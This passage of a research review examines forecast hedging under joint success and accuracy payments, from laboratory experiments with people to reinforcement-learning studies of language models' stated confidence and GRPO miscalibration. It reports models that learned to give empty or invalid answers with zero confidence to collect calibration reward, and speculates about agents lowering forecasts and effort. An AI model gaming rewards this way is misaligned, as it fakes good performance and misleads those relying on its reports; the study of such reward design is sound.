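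Comparing treatments gives better evidence of hedging than measuring how far reports fall from the true probability, because people also misreport for other reasons. Ten of the events were simple ranges, such as a number between 1 and 25 out of 100. Ten others had the same probabilities but depended on the sum of the two dice, so their odds took more arithmetic to work out. With no bonus, the fitted report for a 70 percent event was 0.65 in the simple version and 0.61 in the sum version, a difference about as large as the effect of the smaller bonus. Expected utility cannot explain this difference, because the odds and payments were the same in both versions. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated the harder odds as ambiguous.

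### Bets, larger scores and unpaid reports

Participants in the two betting treatments received 2,000 francs and could stake any part of it on the event. A winning bet paid back two or four times the stake. In theory, someone who bets part of the money should give the same report whatever the probability and vary only the size of the bet. Participants' reports still rose with the probability, but less steeply than those of people who could not bet.

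The bets were also less extreme than predicted. On average, people staked something on very unlikely events and held something back on nearly certain ones. As expected, though, they bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the group without bets did, and their reports were more biased where their bets were larger.

Multiplying the forecast score by ten moved reports sharply towards 0.5, even without a bonus. The top payment was now 40,000 francs, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. The fitted report for a 70 percent event fell to 0.57, as low as with the larger bonus. The exponential agent with a = 0.77 would report 0.54. Raising the forecast payment to get more careful answers may therefore make reports less honest.

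The least biased reports came from people who earned nothing for accuracy. They saw the table with the large payments and chose as if the payments were real, but received a flat 3,000 francs. Their reports were also the noisiest. The random part of a report had a standard deviation of 0.133, compared with 0.107 in the group actually paid by the ordinary score. Among the ten simple events, they put neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the paid group. Averaging over many events would reduce this noise but not the bias in paid reports. A manager deciding on a single experiment has only one report, and may prefer a paid one because it is less noisy.

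### A game with a hidden hedge

Blanco and colleagues tested 282 people in nine treatments in London and Copenhagen. They compared people paid for both a decision and a forecast with people paid for only one of the two, chosen at random. The second group received twice as much per point, so both groups could expect similar earnings. Random payment should remove the reason to hedge, so any hedging should appear as a difference between the groups.

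Their first game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player either ends the game, which pays both players 10, or trusts the second player. If trusted, the second player either cooperates, which pays 14 each, or takes 17 and leaves the first with 7. Ten people took part in each session. Each participant decided what to do as the second player, then guessed how many of the other nine had chosen to cooperate, and finally decided what to do as the first player. The guess earned up to 15 under the quadratic score.

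Trusting the other player is a bet that they will cooperate. A risk-averse person who trusts and is paid for both the game and the guess can hedge by guessing a lower cooperation rate than they expect. Being able to hedge might also lead some people to trust who otherwise would not.

Blanco and colleagues found neither effect. Of the 30 people paid for both tasks, 16 chose to trust, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for only one. Among those who trusted, the average guess of how many of the nine others would cooperate was 6.13 for people paid for both tasks and 6.18 for people paid for one. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, though about a quarter of those paid for both tasks said they had made a less extreme guess to reduce their risk. They had noticed the risk in the forecast score, but not that they could use the forecast as insurance for the other task.

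This result is weak evidence that hedging is absent. The comparison of guesses involves 33 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 out of nine, or roughly 0.13 as a probability. The smaller bonus in Ouagadougou lowered the fitted report for a 70 percent event by only 0.04, and a test with 33 people would probably not detect an effect that small. Blanco and colleagues also point out that at ordinary levels of risk aversion, hedging in this game is worthwhile only for a narrow range of beliefs.

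Blanco and colleagues also ran a version closer to a research agent's situation, in which one person made an investment with a fixed probability of success. The incentives were the same as in the first player's decision, and they again found no hedging. They report that an earlier study by Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair found no significant difference in forecast accuracy between traders in an experimental asset market and observers paid only for forecasts.

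### A game with an obvious hedge

The second game made hedging easy to see. Two players each choose X or Y, and both earn nothing if they choose the same letter. If they choose different letters, the one who chose X gets 16 and the other gets 14. Each player also guesses the other's choice and states how certain they are. A guess made with full certainty pays 15 if right and nothing if wrong.

| Choice and guess | Total if the other player picks X | Total if the other player picks Y |
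|---|---|---|
| Choose X, guess Y | 0 | 31 |
| Choose Y, guess X | 29 | 0 |
| Choose X, guess X | 15 | 16 |
| Choose Y, guess Y | 14 | 15 |

The last two rows are hedges because the guess pays exactly when the choice fails. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 people (32.5 percent) hedged with a fully certain guess. When a random draw decided which task paid, 12 of 74 (16.2 percent) made the same choices. If the payment rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 6 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.058).

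The questionnaires give clearer evidence. When people were paid for both tasks, 37.5 percent described the hedge in their own words, compared with 2.7 percent under random payment. Of the 13 people who hedged when paid for both tasks, 11 described the hedge, while none of the 12 who made the same choices under random payment did.

Some people noticed the hedge and turned it down. A few said they preferred the chance of a larger payment. Others expected most people to choose X and guess X, so they chose Y and guessed X to collect 29. Their forecasts were honest, but the payment scheme had changed the behaviour they were forecasting. Comparing how often people hedge with and without the opportunity therefore misses part of the scheme's effect. Something similar could happen if several research agents forecast one another's reports.

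People also seem to stop looking for insurance once they find some. When Blanco and colleagues added a safe guess that paid the same amount whatever happened, hedging almost disappeared, although a hedge would have paid more. The quadratic score also has a safe choice, a report of 0.5. This may help to explain why the large bonus in Ouagadougou lowered the fitted report for a 70 percent event only to 0.57, not to the predicted 0.38. To hedge fully, people would have had to report below 0.5, past the row that looked safest.

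### Hedging when only one task pays

Random payment appears to stop deliberate insurance between the two tasks, but about one person in six still made choices that looked like hedges. Explaining in the instructions that good earnings in one task could not make up for bad earnings in the other did not reduce this share, which was 16.7 percent with the explanation and 15.4 percent without it. Misunderstanding the payment rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

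Some of these choices were close to random. Many people said they could not predict the other player, and one explained a choice "just because my initial is Y". Other people could have been maximizing their average payment. Choosing X pays slightly more than choosing Y, so a person who thinks the other player has a 50 to 53 percent chance of choosing X earns the most on average by choosing X and guessing that the other player will too.

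Four people gave a reason that Blanco and colleagues had not expected, and six more gave it in related treatments. They wanted to be right in exactly one task, because this guaranteed them a 50 percent chance of being paid. Suppose a person thinks that the other player will choose X with probability 0.6. Choosing Y and guessing X then gives a 60 percent chance of being right in both tasks, and so of being paid. Choosing X and guessing X gives a 50 percent chance of being paid, but that chance comes from the random draw and does not depend on the 0.6 being correct. An ambiguity-averse person who doesn't trust the 0.6 may prefer the guaranteed 50 percent chance.

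The same motive could affect a research agent paid by coin toss, because it rarely knows the odds of a new experiment succeeding as well as it knows the odds of a coin. Random payment removes the insurance motive only if the agent is willing to rely on its own probability estimate.

### Lottery tickets in practice

Paying in lottery tickets should make even a risk-averse person report honestly. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced a version of this method that became popular among experimenters. Hossain and Okui found that it produced more accurate reports than the ordinary quadratic score, though not necessarily honest ones.

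Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested how people respond when they know what the tickets are worth. Participants in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example 80 percent, and then reported that chance, so the task required no judgement. The quadratic score of the report set their chance of winning $8. All participants read that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

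One group also saw the chances of winning that went with each possible report. This group gave a false report 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent in a group that did not see these chances. When the true chance was not 50 percent, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 percent. Only the group that saw the chances of winning tended to err towards 50 percent.

These odds make a false report look attractive. If the true chance of red is 80 percent, reporting 70 percent instead lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue. The 15-point gain is easier to notice than the fact that blue is a quarter as likely as red. The false report lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, from 84 to 83 percent.

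Danz and colleagues tried several other ways of presenting the payments:

| What participants saw | False reports |
|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| A verbal description of the payment rule, without numbers | 24.5% |
| Only the statement that accuracy is best | 21.7% |

The calculator did the arithmetic for people and removed the tendency to err towards the middle. But many false reports remained, so difficulty in combining the two chances was only part of the problem. When 162 other participants chose between the pairs of lottery tickets with no mention of forecasting, most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. As the theory of lottery payment implies, the participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported, so risk aversion does not explain the misreports.

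The same problem arose when Danz and colleagues tested the ordinary quadratic score online with 60 people in each group. When the true chance was not 50 percent, 39.2 percent of reports were false with the payment numbers and 25.6 percent without them. Risk aversion may therefore explain only part of the pull towards 0.5 in Ouagadougou, where participants chose directly from a table of payments. If so, the value of a = 0.77 is too high and the predicted effect of the bonuses is too large, which would explain part of the gap between predicted and actual behaviour.

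Later work supports these doubts about lottery payment. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data, without adding participants, and confirmed the bias towards the middle. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) collected new data to compare two lottery-based methods with simply asking people and paying nothing for accuracy. Hossain and Okui's method led to larger errors than simply asking, and took more time and effort. People who were better at reasoning about probabilities did not make smaller errors with it.

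The design of the task can help people report their beliefs accurately. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, Hao and Houser (2012) compared two versions of a lottery-based method proposed by Karni, one that asks for a probability outright and one that uses a clock. The clock version produced more accurate reports when enough participants were naive about the method, partly because more people followed the best strategy under it.

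These experiments show that paying people in lottery tickets does not reliably make them report honestly. They paid only for the forecast, so they do not test whether tickets would stop people from hedging when success is also rewarded in tickets.

### Fans who refuse to hedge

People often refuse to hedge when their stake is emotional rather than financial. A fan can soften a defeat by betting on the opposing team, but Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, found that people were very reluctant to make such bets. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, counts six tests in the study, covering supporters of US presidential candidates and fans of professional and college sports teams.

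Morewedge and colleagues attribute people's reluctance to bet against their own side to what such a bet would signal about them. Neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging explained it. However, *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams* (Agha and Tyler, 2016) describes devoted fans who do place such bets, some of them so that the money will offset an expected disappointment.

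A scientist who has spent years defending a hypothesis may be reluctant to give it a low forecast, just as a fan is reluctant to bet on the rival team. People feel no loyalty to dice, so experiments with dice may overstate how much such a scientist would lower a forecast to hedge. The comparison is loose, however, because reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 is much less disloyal than betting on the rival team.

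Wishful thinking would also raise forecasts, but by changing what the person believes. Someone who wants an event to happen may come to think it more likely and honestly report that higher probability. In ordinary forecasts, wishful thinking and hedging can cancel out, and an observer who sees only the report cannot separate their effects.

The Ouagadougou bonuses provide a limited test of wishful thinking, because they gave people a reason to want the event. If wishful thinking had been the main influence, reports should have risen with the bonus. Reports of likely events fell instead, so hedging must have outweighed any wishful thinking. The slightly higher fitted reports for unlikely events could reflect wishful thinking, but a general tendency to report closer to 0.5 would produce the same pattern. Known odds also limit wishful thinking, which could have more influence in research, where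 nobody can calculate the right answer.

### Experience with the payments and forecasts of one's own work

Most of these participants worked under the payment scheme only once, for an hour or two. In Ouagadougou, they made all 30 choices before learning any result, and in the games they made each decision once. They could not learn from experience that a lower report pays better after a failure.

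In one of the Pittsburgh treatments, participants began with no numbers about the payments, but after each round they saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned them. The share of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Participants learned to misreport from this feedback alone, within ten rounds, although honesty would have given them a better chance of winning throughout. Brief experiments may therefore understate the distortion in a scheme that people use every day.

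Participants also had no control over the dice or urns, so a low report cannot reflect a plan to work less. In research, the forecaster's skill and effort affect the outcome.

Danz and colleagues came closer to that situation when they repeated an earlier study of gender and competition. Students did timed addition, competed in a tournament in groups of four, and then stated their chances of having finished in each place, earning lottery tickets for accuracy. Among students who saw no numerical information about the tickets, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw it, men's reports were closer to the middle, and the gap was only 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

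The payment details thus hid a difference in people's confidence about their own performance, which was visible in the other group's reports. But these students made their forecasts after finishing the work. A research agent forecasts before running the experiment, so it can still change how hard it tries after hedging against failure.

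## Training experiments: language models rewarded for success and calibration

People bring their own attitudes to risk into a laboratory, whereas an AI agent gets much of its behaviour from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that received higher rewards. This training usually aims to maximise the average reward. A model that fully achieved this would act like the theory's risk-neutral agent and have no reason to hedge.

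### Average reward and what can distort it

In the running example, the honest report of 0.70 earns more reward on average than the hedged report of 0.47, so training favors the honest report if the model tries both over many experiments. The hedged report earns more when an experiment fails, but a failure does not leave the model short of anything that would make extra reward more valuable.

This argument holds only if the training algorithm uses the rewards unchanged. If a developer takes the square root of each total, perhaps to keep large rewards from dominating, the algorithm maximizes the average of a concave function of the total, which is the definition of risk aversion. By the hedging formula, the best report then falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Capping the total at 1 lowers the best report to 0, because every success then earns 1 whatever the model reported, and the report affects the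 reward only after a failure.

Training may also stop before it reaches the best report. A small misstatement barely lowers the average reward, while the reward for a single experiment varies by more than 1 depending on the outcome, so small errors can remain even after a lot of training.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on almost exactly the payments of the running example. The model answers a question and then states its confidence q that the answer is correct. With x equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

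reward = x − (q − x)²

This is the running example's total with B = 1, less a constant of 1 that affects no choice.

The theorem shows that, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is correct. It also shows that, among answers with calibrated confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest average reward.

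As the theory of fixed success rewards implies, the first part holds for a reward of any size, but the second is guaranteed only if B is at least 1. Suppose B is 0.5 and the best available answer has a 0.2 chance of being right. Giving that answer with a stated confidence of 0.2 earns −0.06 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. An unbounded log score can fail the second part at any B, because for a sufficiently unlikely answer the average penalty for honest uncertainty exceeds the average reward for being right.

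Damani and colleagues showed this failure in a small prediction game. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to guess the next one, but it could give an invalid answer. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 and got nothing right, compared with 34.4 percent right with the squared error. The log score did not cause the same collapse on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5 percent.

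The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In a third of the training questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and in another third they removed both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on mathematics problems. The calibration error reported below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence.

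| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

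The HotpotQA result also limits how much the model can have hedged. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most 0.03 too low. An agent with exponential utility and a = 1 would report 0.16 to 0.23 less than its belief at beliefs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Shading of 0.03 or less implies a risk aversion below roughly 0.2, provided the model's beliefs were right on average. If they were too high, hedging could have cancelled the error. On unfamiliar questions, the remaining errors were toward overconfidence, with the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers adding up to more than 1.

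Damani and colleagues confirmed the case for a success reward by training a model on the squared error alone. The model already answered well, but when they rewarded only calibration, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, much like an agent that proposes hopeless experiments because it can predict their failure.

In another experiment, a second model was trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were correct, so it had no stake in their success. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the model that judged its own answers. On mathematics both had an error of 0.10, but the separate forecaster was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so neither arrangement was clearly better overall.

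### How GRPO produces overconfident forecasts

Damani and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) but left out its usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In standard GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts like those with positive results more likely and attempts like those with negative results less likely.

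*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows why dividing by the standard deviation matters when a model forecasts a chance event. Suppose an experiment has a 0.7 chance of success, and a group contains three forecasts, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, graded with the quadratic score. After a success, the scores are close together, at 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96. After a failure, they are further apart, at 0.64, 0.51 and 0.36. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the differences after a failure more than those after a success, so failures have too little effect on training.

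| Forecast | Score minus group average, after success | Score minus group average, after failure | Average over both outcomes | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.063 | 0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.43 |

Without the division, training favors only the honest forecast. With it, training favors 0.8 most.

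The error then grows as training continues. When forecasts cluster around some number q, the scores after a failure are about q/(1 − q) times as spread out as those after a success. By the earlier formula for outcome-dependent weights, training therefore favors a forecast whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability and the current forecast are both 0.7, the favored forecast is 0.84. Once the model forecasts 0.84, the favored forecast rises to 0.93. Forecasts drift towards 1 for any event more likely than not, and towards 0 for any event less likely than not.

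Bereket and Leskovec observed this in simulated data, where GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest or highest number available. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological experiments to predict whether disturbing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. They rewarded forecasts with a log score and compared GRPO with two other algorithms. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation.

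| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Leaving out the division fixed the miscalibration. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the right outcome a probability above 50 percent, was almost the same throughout, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

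The distortion comes from the algorithm, not from hedging against failure. When the whole group forecasts one shared result, a success reward would not change the distortion, because either every attempt receives B or none does, and subtracting the average removes B. Forecasts for experiments likely to succeed can help an auditor distinguish the two problems, because GRPO's division pushes a forecast of 0.7 up, whereas hedging pulls it down. For experiments unlikely to succeed, both push the forecast down, at least when B is 1 or more.

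Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. For these questions, the division gives too much weight to outcomes under which the model's scores vary little. This can make a forecast too confident, but it can also flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. In tests on real-world events, the division worsened probability scores and left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged.

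### A margin between correct and incorrect answers

Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, correct and wrong answers earn the same amount if the stated confidence is 0. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, worried that this gives a model too little reason to try. The incentive can indeed be small. If the model's best answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct, giving it with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for giving up. If the squared error counts for a third as much, the same answer earns 0.07 on average.

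They trained agents that search a collection of Wikipedia articles before answering. One version used the original reward, another cut the weight on the squared error to a third, and another used a new reward that guarantees a margin:

after a correct answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
after a wrong answer: −β₂q²

Every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. But the two weights, β₁ and β₂, can differ, since Xuan and colleagues require only that both be positive. The report with the highest average reward satisfies

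q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × (β₁/β₂)

so honesty is optimal only if the weights are equal. With β₂ twice β₁, a model with a belief of 0.7 does best to report 0.54. This is the distortion from scoring one outcome more heavily than the other, and it affects a risk-neutral model.

If both weights equal β, the formula reduces to the original design with a larger success reward, and B is 1 + 1/β in units of the forecast score. The margin reward with both weights at one half therefore gives B = 3, as does multiplying the squared error by one third. The two designs indeed produced similar results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

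| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Correctness and squared error (B = 1) | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Squared error at one third (B = 3) | 44.5% | 0.307 |
| Margin reward | 45.5% | 0.303 |

The original reward gave the best calibration but halved accuracy. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the same questions instead rose from 61.1 to 65.2 percent, but on a harder set of factual questions it fell from 40.7 to 24.4 percent. A success reward that is just large enough in theory may be too small in practice for a weak model on hard questions.

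These models also seem to have stated near-certainty most of the time. The average squared error equals the calibration error when every stated confidence is 0 or 1, and the two differ by less than 0.01 for the 3B and 4B models trained on any of the three calibration rewards. Xuan and colleagues trained with GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of sampled answers to a question. If they kept that division, it would have pushed confidence to the extremes on questions where a group's answers were all right or all wrong. Their calibration errors may therefore reflect the algorithm as well as the reward.

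The type of tool also affected overconfidence. Before adding any calibration reward, Xuan and colleagues compared models that answered directly with models trained to use tools. On Natural Questions, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 with search. On competition mathematics, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 when the model could run code. They suggest that a failed program clearly signals an error, whereas a search nearly always returns something. A research agent that reads papers before forecasting and runs code only afterwards would make its forecast after getting only the misleading kind of feedback.

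### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Another way to keep success from influencing the forecast is to train the two parts of the output on different rewards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) reward the words of the answer only for correctness and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. A success reward then never enters the update to the stated confidence, so the model cannot learn to use its forecast as insurance, even if the algorithm is risk-averse.

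Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward makes learning harder. When a model is overconfident, the change that most improves its accuracy tends to worsen its calibration, and vice versa. This is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. Across five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8 percent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128 when the rewards were separate, and 56.5 percent with an error of 0.139 when they were combined. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from their own method, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and the calibration error rose to 0.258.

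But their confidence reward is not a proper score. It is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target that combines the correctness of the individual answer with the success rate of the whole group. Absolute distance rewards exaggeration when the target is a single yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the model's belief and the group's success rate are both 0.7, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 after a correct answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.85 instead of 0.7. Keeping the rewards separate protects the forecast from the success reward, but the forecast still needs its own proper score.

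A later comparison gives some reason to take this flaw seriously. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same base model with both methods and again found that separate rewards gave higher accuracy on mathematics, 72.2 against 68.2 percent. This time separate rewards gave worse calibration, with an error of 0.217 against 0.159 on mathematics and 0.153 against 0.075 on programming tasks. The improper score would produce this pattern, but the two groups of researchers also trained their models differently.

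Fan and colleagues propose a method that reads the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols instead of having the model write a number. The training program adjusts this confidence directly to reduce the squared error, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves the answer. They report better accuracy and calibration than either earlier method in both subjects. For example, after training only on code, the calibration error on mathematics problems was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for the combined reward.

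Fan and colleagues' method also gives surprising results extra weight, but only in learning about the answer. Stated confidence isn't rewarded for surprise, so the method avoids the distortion of a surprise bonus. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy in both subjects. A designer of research agents could similarly have them learn more from unexpected findings without rewarding their forecasts for the surprise.

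Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately does not fully separate them, because they share one model and training on one can change the other. Damani and colleagues first trained a model for correctness, then rewarded only the words about confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the combined reward.

### Attitudes to risk in language models

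Even if training on average reward gives a model no reason to hedge, the model may already have learned risk aversion from human writing or earlier training. This matters most when a user describes the payments in a prompt without training the model further, because the model then responds with its existing attitude to risk.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured models' attitudes to risk by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. They raised the sure amount one token at a time and recorded where the model switched to it. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on this scale. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, so OpenAI's newer models were almost exactly risk-neutral in this task.

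Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models. It switched at 9.10 when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. If 20 tokens correspond to one unit of payment in the running example, these choices imply a risk aversion of about a = 0.16 and a = 0.6, respectively. With B = 1 and a belief of 0.7, agents with those values would report about 0.65 and 0.55. The conversion is only illustrative, because nobody knows whether a model treats a promised research reward like a gamble over tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

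The models became more cautious as the stakes grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8 percent below the gamble's average payoff. For Opus 5, the gap between the sure amount and the average payoff grew from about 5 to 15 percent. A model that forecasts honestly when little depends on the result might therefore still distort its forecast for an important experiment.

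Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more often risk-neutral because they calculate each option's average payment and choose the larger. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason before answering or see all the choices together, which makes the calculation easier. This could also explain why Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. Those models had to answer with a single token when choosing between investments, so they had no room to calculate. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also found caution. When a gamble and a sure payment had the same average, most models took the gamble only 11 to 38 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because it shows that the models preferred certainty but not how much they would give up for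 it.

These attitudes are not always stable enough for a designer to adjust the payments to correct for them. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a plainly inferior one, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. They also showed that further training can precisely set an open model's degree of risk aversion. Training the agent towards risk neutrality before paying it for both forecasts and results may therefore be more practical than adjusting the payments. Whether an attitude learned from investment choices would carry over to research forecasts is unknown.

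### Correct answers and positive findings

The combined rewards in these experiments reward correct answers, not positive findings. A model that solves a mathematics problem has done what the user wanted, but a research agent can run an experiment perfectly and still lose the success reward because the result is negative. The gene experiments of Bereket and Leskovec are closer to research in this respect, but they rewarded only the forecast and gave nothing extra for a positive result.

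A research agent also forecasts before doing the work, whereas the models of Damani and colleagues stated their confidence after writing the answer, when they could no longer affect whether it was correct. A low forecast gives the agent less reason to make the experiment work. Training could then settle on low forecasts and little effort, and the forecasts would look well calibrated because the experiments would fail.

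None of these studies varies the success reward alone and measures how the forecast responds. Xuan and colleagues came closest by cutting the weight on the squared error to a third, which raised B from 1 to 3. The calibration error of their smallest model rose from 0.091 to 0.307, but its accuracy also doubled, so it was forecasting the success of different answers. Calibration error also has no sign, so it does not show whether reported confidence fell, as it would under hedging. Fan and colleagues varied the weight on calibration from 0.01 to 0.10, and every value restored calibration. In their method the success reward does not train the stated confidence, so even a risk-averse algorithm would not have produced hedging.

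## Observation: researchers and AI agents forecasting their own results

Scientists regularly forecast the results of studies they designed and will run themselves, and AI agents have begun to do the same. Nobody pays them under a proper scoring rule, so hedging can't be observed directly in their records. The records do show in which direction forecasts err when the forecaster influences the result, and any payment scheme will apply to forecasters who already make these errors.

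### Investigators and their clinical trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), from Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University, wrote to the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 answered. Each gave the probability of three events: a statistically significant result in favor of the treatment, full recruitment of the planned number of patients, and closure by the date first registered. They received no payment for answering or for accuracy.

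| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result for the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closure on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

All three averages were too high. Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on their trials' results and much worse on recruitment and timing. Their forecasts of results did help distinguish positive trials from non-positive ones, though. In about three-quarters of random pairs of one positive and one non-positive trial, the investigator of the positive trial had given the higher forecast.

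The errors were largest for the events that investigators can influence most. An investigator can open another recruiting site or work harder to meet a deadline, but can't change whether a drug works. Benjamin and colleagues connect the timing forecasts to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Only one investigator in six responded, and only 104 trials had reported a result when the analysis began. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with reported results were somewhat more likely to be positive, in which case the true gap between forecasts and results is larger than 16 points. The gaps for recruitment and timing may be overestimated, because forecasts of both were somewhat more accurate among the trials with all three outcomes known.

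### Why forecasts of one's own work run high

Statistical power alone makes some of the forecasts hard to defend. Trial designers often choose a sample size that gives 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assume. An investigator who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it works that well, and a 30 percent chance that it does nothing, should forecast about 57 percent, including a small allowance for a false positive. Even an investigator certain of the assumed effect should forecast 80 percent. Yet 22 percent of those surveyed gave their trial a 90 percent chance or better.

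Investigators have a reason to inflate their forecasts whenever a high forecast helps a project get approved for funding. They can also inflate them to protect their reputation, even when no formal decision depends on the forecast, since an investigator who doubts a trial in public will find it harder to recruit colleagues and patients. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some of their respondents may have wanted to project confidence, or felt they ought to, despite private doubts.

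Others probably believed what they said. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of 210 researchers, 39 percent said they often hoped for one result over another and 40 percent said they sometimes did. Most also said they could often or always set such biases aside and run a fair test. If hoping for a result makes researchers think it more likely, as wishful thinking might have done in the laboratory experiments, they will honestly report forecasts that are too high.

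Optimism can also come from how researchers choose projects. An investigator might have ten candidate treatments, each with a 40 percent chance of success, and estimate each chance with some error. The investigator then tests the treatment with the highest estimate, perhaps 60 percent. Even if the ten estimates are right on average, the one for the tested treatment may be too high.

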